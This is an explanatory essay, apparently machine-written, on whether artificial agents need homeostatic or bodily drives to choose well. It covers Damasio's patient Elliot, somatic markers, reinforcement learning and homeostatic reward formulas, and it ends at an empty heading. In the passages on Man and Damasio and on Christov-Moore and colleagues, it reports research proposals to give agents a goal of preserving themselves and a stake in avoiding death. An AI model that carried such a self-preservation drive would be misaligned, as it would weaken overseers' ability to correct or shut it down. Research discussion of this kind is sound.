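# Homeostatic and bodily drives in artificial agents, and whether good choices depend on them

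## The question and the concepts it needs

An artificial agent is a computer program, with or without a robot attached, that chooses an action, observes what follows and chooses again. Researchers commonly train such agents to accumulate reward, a number the agent receives after each step. An animal, by contrast, has a body to keep warm, fed and undamaged. Homeostatic drives in artificial agents are engineered counterparts of those needs, such as the need to keep a simulated energy level topped up. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers suspect, largely because of the case of one neurological patient, that an agent without such drives will choose badly however well it reasons.

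### Elliot

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot. Elliot had a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes that cover the brain. It had grown to the size of a small orange above the nasal cavities and pressed both frontal lobes upward. Surgeons removed it along with the frontal tissue it had destroyed. Scans showed damage to the underside and inner face of both frontal lobes, and to the white matter at the core of the right one. The damage was worst in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), which is low and near the midline at the front of the brain. The areas for movement and language were intact.

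Elliot passed the tests that usually detect frontal damage, which Damasio had expected him to fail. He scored average or superior on every part of the Wechsler intelligence scale, and his memory and attention were sound. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the examiner changes the sorting rule and the patient has to notice and switch, he completed six categories in seventy sorts, which most patients with frontal damage cannot do. His results on a standard personality inventory were also normal. Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver then tested him on social and moral problems. Elliot thought of as many solutions to awkward situations as healthy people did, considered the consequences of actions more often than they did, and reasoned about moral dilemmas at an advanced level.

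At work, meanwhile, Elliot might spend a whole afternoon deliberating whether to sort a client's documents by date, size or relevance. He lost that job and then others. He put all his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner, despite his friends' warnings, and went bankrupt. He also divorced twice. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) quotes a case report on a patient known as EVR, whose history matches Elliot's so closely that he is almost certainly the same man. To choose a restaurant, EVR spent hours on seating plans, menus and management, drove to each place to see how busy it was, and still could not decide.

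Damasio eventually noticed how little any of this troubled Elliot, who told the story of his ruin like a spectator. After looking at pictures of burning houses and injured people, Elliot remarked that such things had once moved him and no longer did. Damasio suspected that this coldness kept Elliot from valuing some options more than others. He also left open the possibility that a subtler fault in working memory made Elliot lose track of options before he could choose among them. Damasio's later explanation rests on somatic markers, which are bodily feelings that past experience attaches to kinds of option and that bias later choices for or against them. By the time of the book, he had studied twelve patients with similar damage and found both poor decisions and flat emotion in all of them.

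The tests had missed the defect partly because most of them didn't require a decision. Four of Saver's five tasks required only a description of options or outcomes. After listing plenty of workable options, Elliot added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

### The same question about machines

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, brought up a case of this sort in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). Speaking from memory, he described a man who had lost all emotion through a stroke or an accident, still did well on tests, and needed hours to choose his socks. Sutskever wondered what this implied about the role of built-in emotions in making a person a workable agent at all, and whether an AI system could get the same thing from its training. He thought it possible but not obvious.

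Sutskever had a reason to ask. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that language models did very well on hard tests but stumbled at ordinary work. When told of a bug in its code, a model would introduce a second one, and when told of the second, it would bring back the first. He suggested that training might make models too narrow, that developers might pick training exercises that resemble the tests, and that models might generalise poorly from what they had practised. None of these explanations involves emotion. The models' failures resemble Elliot's, but passing tests and failing at work can have more than one cause, so the resemblance alone cannot show that the models fail because they lack a body.

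### Reward, return, policy and value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward by trial and error. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its battery charge is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or go back to base and recharge. Each can brings a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue and recharge the robot, and the reward is −3.

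A policy is the agent's rule for choosing, which gives for each situation the action to take or the probability of taking it. "Search on a high charge, recharge on a low one" is a policy, and so is "always search". To compare policies one needs the return, the sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ slightly below 1, the return is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

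The action with the higher expected immediate reward can lead to a lower expected return, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that a completed search yields one can, a search begun on a high charge leaves the charge low half the time, a search begun on a low charge drains the battery one time in five, and γ is 0.9. On a low charge, searching has an expected immediate reward of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, while recharging has 0, so a robot that considered only the next reward would search. But starting from a low charge, the expected return is about 4.0 if the robot always searches and about 6.2 if it recharges whenever its charge is low.

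A value function is a learned estimate of the return an agent can expect from a situation or an action. A robot can use one to detect that it is doing badly before the end of the day. In his talk with Patel, Sutskever gave the example of a chess player who loses a piece and knows at once, before losing the game, that something went wrong. He added that training without a value function can reach the same results, but more slowly.

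The can-collecting robot has a battery, but its charge hardly counts as a need. The reward doesn't refer to the charge itself, which matters only through its effect on cans collected and rescues. With the figures above, the robot would do best never to recharge if rescues carried no penalty. Sutton and Barto also treat the body as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and sensors and even an animal's muscles and skeleton, because the agent cannot change them at will.

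### Homeostasis and allostasis

Homeostasis instead makes regulating the inner quantity the goal. An internal variable is a quantity inside the agent, such as energy or temperature, that changes over time and that the agent's actions can affect. Its set point is the value at which it should stay, and homeostasis means keeping such variables within the range that the organism or machine needs. Interoception is the sensing of one's own bodily state, which for a machine means observing its own internal variables. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, connect these ideas to reward through drive (D), a measure of how far the internal variables are from their set points. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, reward is the reduction of a drive. A can-collecting robot built this way would be rewarded for bringing its charge closer to the set point,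 and cans would have value only if they helped it do so.

A thermostat corrects a deviation after it occurs, turning on the heating once the room has cooled. Animals often act beforehand, which physiologists call allostasis. Yoshida and colleagues illustrate it with an earlier simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, in which a bell rings before a simulated animal is exposed to cold. In the early trials, the animal's temperature drops every time. Later it learns to shiver only when the bell rings, which warms it by about as much as the cold will cool it. Acting early helps if the deviation it causes is smaller than the one it prevents.

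In some accounts of allostasis, the set point itself moves with circumstances. The simulated animal anticipated deviations with a fixed set point, because it learned to maximise return, which depends on future deviations as well as the present one. For the same reason, such an agent can tolerate a deviation for a while. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, in which body temperature leaves its normal range and helps to end an infection. The robot that gives up cans to recharge makes a similar trade, but its aim is to collect more cans over time.

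### What language-model agents lack

A language-model agent is a large language model that repeatedly chooses actions, through tools or text, and sees their results. Its developers first train the model to predict text, using a vast amount of human writing. They then train it by reinforcement learning, setting it problems in areas such as mathematics or programming. The model may take many thousands of steps to produce a solution, which a grader then scores. In the simplest version, as Sutskever described it to Patel, the training procedure uses that one score as the signal for every step. He said that value functions did not play a prominent part at the time, but that he expected them to. Neither kind of training gives the model an energy level, damage or fatigue to keep within bounds. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), including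 Damasio, similarly say that models that handle images as well as text generally have no working form of internal control or of monitoring their own internal state.

To say that such an agent "lacks a body" can mean several things:

- It has no physical body, so no limbs or sensors with which to act on the world. Kadambi and colleagues call the missing property external embodiment, and most research on embodied AI is about supplying it.
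- It has no regulated internal variables. Their term for this property is internal embodiment, and it can come apart from hardware. The simulated animal regulates a temperature without having any flesh, while a factory arm that earns a point for every object it places has plenty of hardware and may regulate nothing.
- It has no learned sense of how well things are going. In reinforcement learning a value function supplies this, and a chess program can have a very good one with no body and no internal variables.

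Elliot fits none of these neatly. He had a body, and nothing in Damasio's account suggests that it had stopped regulating its temperature or blood sugar. On Damasio's reading, Elliot's body no longer guided his choices, so he lost the sense that one option was worth more than another. That loss looks most like a missing sense of how well things are going, even though Damasio traces it back to the body. A machine that never had a body is therefore not automatically in Elliot's position. It may have learned to value its options in some other way, though people disagree about whether this is possible.

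Damasio's work is the main source for the view that good choices require a living, vulnerable body, because the feelings that steer choice are perceptions of such a body. For Yoshida and colleagues, an agent's choices suffer if it lacks regulated internal variables, which a robot or a simulation could have as well as an animal. The third view is that reward and learned value are enough. This fits Sutton and Barto's hypothesis that maximising expected cumulative reward covers everything we mean by goals and purposes. On this view, an agent's choices would suffer only if it lacked a learned sense of how things are going.

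Whether any of these agents is conscious is a separate question. A thermostat regulates temperature, presumably without feeling cold, and one can measure how well an agent chooses without knowing whether it experiences anything. Damasio summed up Elliot's predicament as "to know but not to feel", but this does not by itself show that a machine must feel in order to choose well.

### Risk and uncertainty

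An agent faces risk when it knows the probabilities of the outcomes, and uncertainty when it has to learn or guess them. The can-collecting robot faces risk as long as it knows that the chance of a dead battery is one in five. If its battery is worn and it is in an unfamiliar building, it faces uncertainty. A problem can be hard even when the odds are known. Sutton and Barto point out that one can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

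Damasio thought uncertainty was a large part of what the laboratory tasks had left out. The problems in those tasks stayed as the examiner had set them, whereas in life other people respond to each choice, which changes the situation and calls for another choice. But Elliot could guess well enough from incomplete knowledge when he did not have to act on the guess. He did normally on a test made up of questions like how many giraffes there are in New York City, which require an estimate from limited information.

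Studies of groups of patients are less clear-cut than his case. Messimeris and colleagues report that some found more risk-taking after vmPFC damage and others found no difference. In one study, the patients took more risks only when they got feedback on their choices as they made them. That fits Damasio's idea about changing situations, but it is one result among several that disagree.

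## The view that good choice needs a living, vulnerable body

To explain patients like Elliot, Damasio (1996) proposed in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* that bodily feelings, drawing on past experience, rule out many options before a person reasons through the rest. Someone choosing among twenty restaurants, with five ways each evening might turn out, would otherwise have to weigh a hundred combinations of option and outcome, mostly by guesswork. If bodily feelings rule out seventeen of the restaurants, only fifteen combinations remain.

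### How a somatic marker works

Suppose a woman lends money to a charming acquaintance and never gets it back. On Damasio's account, the experience affects her later choices in these steps:

1. The loss changes her body. Her heart speeds up and her stomach tightens, and her brain registers this in the somatosensory cortices, the areas that map the state of the body.
2. Her vmPFC records a link between this kind of situation and this kind of bodily state. Other areas hold the facts of the loan. Nothing needs to store the feeling, because her brain can produce it again on demand.
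3. Years later, another likeable person asks her for a loan. She recalls relevant facts and pictures how things might go. At almost the same moment, the link in the vmPFC sets off an approximate copy of the old bodily state, through structures such as the amygdala.
4. The bodily state occurs together with the imagined outcome and marks it as bad. She may feel this as alarm. She may also notice nothing, and then it biases her thinking anyway, for instance through the brain chemical dopamine.
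5. She drops the loan, or leans against it, before she has worked out the odds. Then she reasons about the options that remain.

Markers can also be positive and draw a person towards an option. Damasio believed that they strengthen attention and working memory, and may help people hold back a response.

Damasio thought that markers make a problem small enough for reasoning to handle. Without them, he wrote, "options and outcomes become virtually equalized", and the person has to work through the combinations by logic, which is slow and may ignore past experience. That fits the hours EVR spent choosing restaurants. But Damasio also described random and impulsive decisions as a related pattern. Because the hypothesis fits both indecision and rashness, it is hard to test from behaviour alone, and researchers have to measure bodily signals too. Dunn and Lawrence point out in a review that the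 evidence comes largely from the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game with four decks of unknown payoffs.

Damasio had an evolutionary reason for thinking that the markers are bodily. Animals presumably had a way to tell good responses from bad ones when survival was at stake, long before humans faced choices such as picking a business partner. Social and personal choices also tend to end in reward or punishment, and so in pain or pleasure, which the brain represents as states of the body. The same mechanism could therefore guide these choices too. The anatomy is at least compatible with this. The vmPFC receives signals from all the senses, directly or indirectly, and as far as anyone knew in 1996, it was the only frontal region connected to the centres that control the internal organs.

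### The body loop and the as-if body loop

The brain can bring back the bodily state by two routes. In the body loop, the vmPFC triggers changes in the organs, muscles and blood, which the brain then senses. In the as-if body loop, the vmPFC signals the somatosensory cortices directly, and they take on the pattern that the bodily change would have produced. When the woman considers the second loan, her stomach may tighten, or her brain may only represent it as tight. Damasio called both signals somatic because both concern the state of the body.

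Damasio thought that the body loop came first, both in evolution and in each person's development, and that people may now use it less often than the as-if loop. In the discussion printed with his paper, B. J. Everitt, a psychologist at Cambridge, asked whether interfering with the bodily changes would alter people's behaviour. Damasio replied that in most circumstances the brain bypasses the body entirely, so changes in the body should have relatively little effect on reasoning and choice. He said the body matters more during development and in unusual situations. He left the matter open because studies of people with damage to the spinal cord or peripheral nerves suggested that the body might have some effect.

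So even on Damasio's account, an adult can make many good choices with no change in the body at the moment of choosing. But the adult needs a brain that represents a body, and that brain learned from a real body.

### From patients to machines

Damasio later applied the idea to robots. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) objected that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without specifying whose goals. They argued that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have its own overarching goal of preserving itself. A machine with something like homeostasis might care about what it does and evaluate its behaviour in a way that resembles feeling.

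Man and Damasio looked to soft robotics for materials, including electronic skin that detects and locates damage. A robot with such a skin could register a cut as a change in its own state, somewhat as an animal does. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, a robot able to sense threats to its existence would have to develop feelings to guide its behaviour. Man and Damasio also predicted that the robots they were proposing would work better across a range of environments, which is the claim that bears on choice.

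In a proposal published in *Neuron* in April 2026, Kadambi and colleagues apply a similar argument to language models that handle images as well as text. They hold that signals from the body differ in kind from signals about the outside world, because an animal can survive wide variation in what it sees and hears but not in its temperature or blood sugar. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, quotes Kadambi as saying that today's systems "have no built-in costs or disincentives". He also reports the team's testable prediction about choice under uncertainty, that a system with a stronger form of internal embodiment would more often withhold an answer or look for more information when it would otherwise guess wrong.

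The team demonstrates a different kind of failure. They showed models a picture of about a dozen dots marking the joints of a human figure, which people recognise at once. Gemini 2.0 misidentified it as a constellation. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro did much better, but rotating the picture by 20 degrees disrupted the performance of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The models failed to recognise a shape. They had no options to compare and nothing to gain or lose. The failure is also poor evidence that a model needs a body, since later versions improved without one. Kadambi and colleagues themselves expect more training and better architectures to overcome such limitations. They would still regard the models' understanding as statistical, but their argument would then no longer depend on how the models did with the dots.

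They also propose a more relevant test, in which a model would act in a simulated environment while its energy and temperature fluctuated, and would sometimes have to interrupt its task to rest or look for food. A good score would show that the model can manage its energy and temperature. Finding out whether having these variables improves its other choices would also require running the same model without them.

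### Mortality and generalisation

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, 2025) presents the most detailed argument that vulnerability should improve an agent's choices. The researchers want agents that can generalise, meaning that they cope with conditions unlike those they learned in. They think agents need to be mortal to do this.

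In most simulations, death has little consequence. A robot falls off a ledge, the program resets, and the robot tries again. For Christov-Moore and colleagues, however, death is a state in which the agent can no longer act and from which nobody restores it. They call an agent vulnerable to the extent that changes to its sensors, motors or policy make such a state more likely. They also stress that damage comes in degrees. For example, restoring a smashed glass jar takes far more time and energy than putting the lid back on an intact one.

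The argument then relies on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future states. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in a set number of steps. A robot that can reach eight states has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A robot that has permanently broken down can reach only the state it is in, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0.

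An agent that wants to last in a world it can't fully foresee should therefore keep its options open. To do that, it has to know what its actions cause, including what they do to its own sensors and motors. Knowledge of causes carries over to new situations better than rules that link particular situations to particular actions. Christov-Moore and colleagues conclude that mortality pushes an agent towards learning that generalises, and they think mortality can also lead it to care for others.

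They also give feeling a role in this. In the theory they adopt, a good or bad feeling reflects a predicted change in the agent's chances of staying out of terminal states. If the prediction is bad and the agent can't quickly fix the problem, it experiences stress, which signals that it should revise its policy or its model of the world. Such a feeling resembles a somatic marker, but it is a prediction, which a program could in principle compute.

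The argument's weak point is that an agent can need a causal model without having one. A mortal agent that never learns what its actions cause dies, as many animals do when their surroundings change. Mortality can also make learning harder, because the agent can't learn from a mistake that kills it. And an agent can need to last without having a drive to survive. A robot rewarded for every can it collects over ten years also has reason to avoid breaking down, as long as no one will repair it.

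Christov-Moore and colleagues cite simulations as evidence. In some, agents that used their internal state to switch between policies did better than standard agents, and their advantage grew in more complex environments. In others, agents built to keep many future paths open went straight for food when their energy was low and explored more freely the rest of the time. These results may well support giving agents internal variables, but they can't show that an agent has to be alive or have a physical body, because the simulated agents weren't alive and had no physical bodies.

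The team also plans to use simulation in further research. It suggests blurring a simulated agent's vision as its energy falls, weakening its motors with wear, or damaging the policy itself.

### Whether the body has to be alive

Damasio has recently put more weight on being alive. In a September 2026 interview, Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?*, he said that robots are not living and feel no hunger or thirst, and that a computer is not at risk of dying as long as it has electricity. Asked whether having a body would change this, he agreed that someone could unplug a robot or take an axe to it. But he said human vulnerability is different because people are born, grow, decline and die, whereas a robot's switches always work the same way. That last claim is doubtful, since robots' batteries and joints wear out. When asked, Damasio said that engineers could program a robot to decay,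 though he added that nobody knows enough about robots.

Eagleman (2026), in *'I feel, therefore I am'*, reviews Damasio's new book, *Natural Intelligence & the Logic of Consciousness*. Damasio argues that a system without a metabolism has nothing to protect, so it has no stakes, no feeling and therefore no consciousness. He connects feeling to choice through his view that it evolved to label everything else in the mind as good, bad or neutral. He also gives a physical reason to doubt that present computers could feel. The nerves that monitor the inside of the body mostly lack the insulating sheath found on the nerves for sight and hearing, so chemicals in the blood act on them directly. Even so, Damasio calls the prospect of machines with vulnerability, self-concern and slow analogue processes "enticing".

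His main evidence concerns consciousness. Damage to a small part of the brainstem that receives signals from the heart and lungs can abolish consciousness, while people who lose large areas of cortex may remain conscious. But Elliot was conscious throughout and still chose badly, so the brainstem cases may show where consciousness comes from without showing what an agent needs to choose well. Eagleman, a neuroscientist, finds even the argument about consciousness incomplete. He worries that "feeling" may become another name for what needs explaining.

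### Whether anything else could do the job

If Damasio reads the patient studies correctly, people choose badly once bodily feeling stops reaching their decisions. Extending this conclusion to every agent without such feeling requires assuming that nothing else can do the same job, which seems hard to justify. People whose kidneys fail will die without treatment, but a dialysis machine can clean their blood without being alive. Damasio's evolutionary argument doesn't support that assumption, because it explains only how animals came to use bodily signals, and evolution had to work with the bodies they already had.

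One can also describe the job without mentioning a body. An agent has to remember how options of a certain kind turned out and use that memory to favour or avoid similar options. A learned value function does something similar. Damasio noted that Shallice and Burgess had also proposed that decisions require a marker, but had not specified its biological nature, and he accepted that their marker might differ from his.

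The as-if loop is another difficulty for the strict version of the view. If an adult brain can mark an option by representing a bodily change that never happens, then it is relying on a simulation at the moment of choice, and a machine might be able to run one too.

Defenders of the view can reply that the brain's simulation works only because a real body keeps it accurate. For example, someone who imagines that skipping lunch will feel fine learns otherwise when they get hungry that afternoon. On Damasio's account, the body is most involved during development, when the brain has most to learn, and in unusual situations, where an old simulation is most likely to be wrong. A machine whose simulated hunger had no consequences would get no such correction, so its simulation could drift far from anything useful without harming the machine. This would explain why Man and Damasio want machines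 with something to lose, and why Christov-Moore and colleagues want failures to be irreversible.

The reply works well against internal variables that affect nothing else. If a designer adds such a variable and calls it "energy", there is little reason to expect that keeping it high will improve the agent's other choices. The reply also has some force against a machine that stops learning once in use, because its later mistakes no longer change its estimates.

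But a machine can have its estimates corrected without being alive. A robot that gets stranded because it overestimated its battery charge can learn from the mistake if someone recharges it. When a chess program loses after overrating a position, further training can lower its estimate. Nor do real stakes guarantee good choices, because a consequence can improve later choices only if it changes the process that makes them. Elliot lost his savings and several jobs, and his choices did not improve. In *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996), Damasio's group observed that patients like him may realise the consequences of their actions and still fail to act accordingly.

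Some supporters of the view seem willing to drop the requirement for a living body. McNulty reports that Kadambi and colleagues don't think AI has to copy human neurobiology, and would accept a better simulation of how internal states help regulate human behaviour. Their position is close to that of people who would give an agent internal variables to regulate and let it learn from the results, whether or not it has a body that can die.

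## The view that regulated internal variables are enough

On this view, an agent needs an internal variable to keep in balance, but it doesn't have to be alive. A simulated energy level is enough, as long as the agent's actions change that level and the agent's reward depends on it. The most developed version is homeostatic reinforcement learning, where reward is the reduction of a drive.

### From Hull and Ashby to a reward function

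In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals act to reduce drives such as hunger and thirst. His theory dominated the psychology of motivation through the 1940s and 1950s. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) lists several things the theory could not explain. Animals eat and drink before they are short of anything. People work for money, which relieves no bodily need by itself. Food injected into a vein reduces the drive, yet animals don't find it rewarding.

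W. Ross Ashby was a British pioneer of cybernetics known for a self-stabilising machine called the homeostat. According to Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, he wanted a definition of survival that did not depend on what a system was made of. Under his definition, a system survives as long as it keeps its "essential variables" within bounds. In an animal, these include body temperature and blood sugar.

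Classical models of homeostasis could predict when an animal should eat, but they didn't explain how it learns the long series of actions needed to get food in an uncertain world. Reinforcement learning explains how an agent learns such a series, but takes the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin combined the two by computing reward from the state of the body, without changing the learning methods. Their approach also accounts for the value of money, because learning passes value back from food to whatever predicts food.

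### The drive function

For a set of internal variables h₁, h₂ and so on, with set points h₁*, h₂* and so on, the drive is

D = ( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

To compute it, take the gap between each variable and its set point, raise it to the power n, add up the results and take the m-th root. The reward for an action is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

r = D(now) − D(next)

With n = m = 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the set point. Keramati and Gutkin instead require n > m > 1, so the drive rises more steeply the further a variable is from its set point.

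Suppose that energy is the only variable, its set point is 10, n is 4 and m is 2. The formula then reduces to D = (10 − h)². A meal that adds 2 units of energy has these effects:

| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal gives a hungry agent a large reward and a full agent a negative one. In several earlier models, reward was proportional to both the animal's deprivation and the size of the outcome, so a bigger meal was always better. Here, at an energy of 8, a meal of +2 gives a reward of 4, a meal of +4 gives 0 and a meal of +5 gives −5. Keramati and Gutkin propose using this difference to test their model against the earlier ones in experiments.

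The second exponent, m, matters when the agent has more than one need. An agent might also have a water level with its own set point. If it is 6 units short of energy but has enough water, a meal that adds 2 units of energy earns a reward of 20, as before. If it is also 6 units short of water, the meal reduces the drive from √(6⁴ + 6⁴) ≈ 50.9 to √(4⁴ + 6⁴) ≈ 39.4 and earns only about 11.5, so thirst makes food less rewarding. With m = 1, the two needs would add up, and thirst would not affect the value of a meal. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar effects in animals: a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

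### Caution, and when caution kills

The shape of the drive also determines how the agent handles risk. Suppose its energy is 4, and it can have either a sure meal of +2 or an even gamble between nothing and +4. Both add 2 units on average. The sure meal gives a reward of 20. The gamble gives 36 − 4 = 32 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, an average of 16, so the agent takes the sure meal. It avoids the risk without being programmed to, because the first two units of energy reduce the drive by 20 and the next two by only 12. If the drive were just the gap, 10 − h, both options would give an average reward of 2 and the agent would have no preference.

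Keramati and Gutkin found the same caution in a simulated animal. It could stay in either of two compartments, which supplied the same energy on average, just enough to replace what it used. It learned to prefer the compartment with the steadier supply, because rare large deviations carried a larger penalty than frequent small ones.

But suppose the animal will die unless its energy reaches 8 by nightfall. The sure meal brings it only to 6, so it dies. The gamble gives it an even chance of living. If it needed to reach only 6, the sure meal would save it every time and the gamble only half the time. Under the energy budget rule of foraging theory, an animal should avoid risk when its expected intake covers what it needs to survive, and seek risk when it doesn't.

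An agent with the drive (10 − h)² breaks the rule by taking the sure meal at dusk as it would at noon, because its drive at an energy of 6 is 16 whether or not that level is about to kill it. A designer could fix this by adding a penalty, P, for ending the day below 8. The sure meal would then earn 20 − P and the gamble 16 − P/2, so the agent would gamble whenever P was above 8. Regulating an internal variable is therefore not enough for good choices under risk. The drive also has to reflect what threatens the agent, which a smooth curve around a set point may not do.

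### Why maximising reward minimises deviation

Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with this definition of reward, an agent maximizes its return by minimizing its total discounted deviations.

The proof is short. Call the drive at the start D₀ and the drive after each step D₁, D₂ and so on. The return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁ appears once with a minus sign and once multiplied by γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. D₂ appears as −γD₂ and +γ²D₂, which leaves −(1 − γ)γD₂. Collecting the terms gives

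return = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t−1) D_t, summed from t = 1

The agent can't change D₀, its drive before it acted. As long as γ is below 1, (1 − γ) is positive, so the agent can raise the return only by lowering the sum, which adds up all deviations after the initial one and gives earlier ones more weight.

For instance, if the agent starts at an energy of 4 with γ = 0.9, eats three meals of +2 straight away and then stays at its set point, its rewards are 20, 12 and 4, and its return is 20 + 10.8 + 3.24 = 34.04. The other side of the equation gives 36 − 0.1 × (16 + 0.9 × 4), which is also 34.04. If the agent waits two steps before eating the same meals, its return drops to about 27.6.

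With γ = 1 the intermediate deviations cancel, and the return is the starting drive minus the final one. Both plans then earn 36, as does a plan in which the agent starves itself down to an energy of 1 before eating its way back to 10, since its later rewards make up for what it lost on the way down. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal has to discount the future to stay stable, and offer this as an explanation of why animals discount. But the requirement comes from defining reward as a change in drive. An agent that instead lost D points at every step, over a fixed number of steps, would avoid the detour through starvation without discounting.

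The identity also implies that, in the basic model, if rewards stop when the agent dies, its return is the same as if it had lived forever with its drive fixed at the level it had at death. Dying at dusk with an energy of 6 therefore gives the same return as staying mildly hungry forever. This is another reason the agent in the example needs a separate penalty for dying.

Another problem is that an animal can't learn which states are fatal by trying them. Keramati and Gutkin partly answer this with simulated agents that started 30 units from the set point, didn't know what their actions were worth, and moved their internal state by one unit with each action. One agent never got more than 40 units from the set point in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the furthest any got was 61 units. An agent choosing at random rarely moves in the same direction many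 times in a row (the chance of ten outward moves is about one in a thousand), and when it returns to an earlier state, it has already learned that moving further out is penalized. This works because harm comes gradually, so it would not protect an animal from a poison that kills at the first taste.

### How well the model fits animals

Real rats behave much like the simulated animal that learned to shiver at the sound of a bell. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham (1980), who gave rats a distinctive signal each day and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The rats' temperature fell markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the signal without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents also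 learned to warm up in advance when they could either start warming at the signal or do nothing.

Keramati and Gutkin also predict that an animal could learn to press a lever for warmth in response to a signal that cold is coming. In the theories of allostasis they compare with their own, anticipatory responses are only reflexes, so testing this prediction could distinguish the theories.

Food takes time to digest, but the brain responds to it at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that an animal computes its reward from an estimate, based on taste and smell, of how the food will affect its internal state. That state changes only with what the animal actually absorbs. They apply this to an experiment in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. For one group, the yellow key delivered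 water to the mouth. These animals soon pecked it often, then stopped as they became sated. For the other group, it delivered the same amount of water directly to the stomach, and these animals never came to peck it often. The model reproduces both results, and can also explain why food injected into a vein is not rewarding.

Yoshida and colleagues report that Grove and colleagues (2022), who separated the effects of drinking from those of absorption, found that mice can learn to prefer fluids that rehydrate them better. Yoshida and colleagues see this as support for the model, because the animals seem to connect a fluid's taste with its effect inside the body. But the finding also suggests that animals keep correcting the estimate they make from taste. Keramati and Gutkin point out that their proof holds only if this estimate is right on average.

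A wrong estimate can distort choice even if the set point is sensible. One model of overeating adds a fixed bonus to the reward for very tasty food. In the energy example, a meal that adds 2 stops being rewarding once energy reaches 9. With a taste bonus of 4, it stays rewarding until energy reaches 10, as if the set point had moved from 10 to 11.

The closest comparison with measurements concerns salt. Rats usually avoid strong salt solutions but drink them eagerly when a drug has depleted their sodium. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) simulated such rats as agents with a single internal variable, the sodium level. The researchers adjusted the agents' set point, learning rate and other parameters until the agents behaved like depleted rats in a ten-minute test. The real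 rats had been offered sodium and potassium solutions, and only about a tenth of what they drank was the potassium solution.

The researchers then compared the agents with dopamine recordings from rats. Many neuroscientists think dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Over ten infusions of salt into the mouth, the rats' dopamine response was smaller in the last five than in the first five. The difference between received and expected reward shrank in the agents too. Both rats and agents responded strongly to sodium and to lithium, which tastes similar to sodium but does not relieve a sodium deficit. Neither responded strongly to potassium.

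The model fits the data well, but this is a fairly weak test. The dopamine data came from only five or six rats in each comparison, so finding no significant difference between model and data means little. The researchers also rescaled the numbers, so only relative sizes can be compared. The lithium result follows largely from their assumption, based on earlier experiments, that an inexperienced rat can't tell lithium from sodium. The difference between received and expected reward shrinks in any agent that learns what to expect, with or without a drive.

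The effect of need is harder to explain without an internal variable. Rats with enough sodium show no dopamine response to the solution that triggers one in depleted rats. Researchers could also test the model's prediction that depleted rats with access only to lithium will drink it at first, then give it up as they learn that it doesn't help. Duriez and colleagues mention another study in which similar agents matched animals' choices between sodium and water. However, Gutkin, who helped devise the theory, is also an author of the salt study.

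These choices all concern things that animals need to regulate, whereas the choices that ruined Elliot were about jobs, money and people. Keramati and Gutkin say their theory covers only rewards with a regulatory system behind them and that extending it to social rewards or novelty remains a key challenge. Yoshida and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite a proposal by Juechems and Summerfield that people set themselves financial goals, which then work like set points. They also cite evidence that the hypothalamus, a brain region that regulates hunger and thirst, signals whether an animal has had enough company. If that is right, a person might respond to loneliness somewhat as they do to hunger, but this alone would not explain how someone chooses a business partner.

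### Bodies that change by themselves

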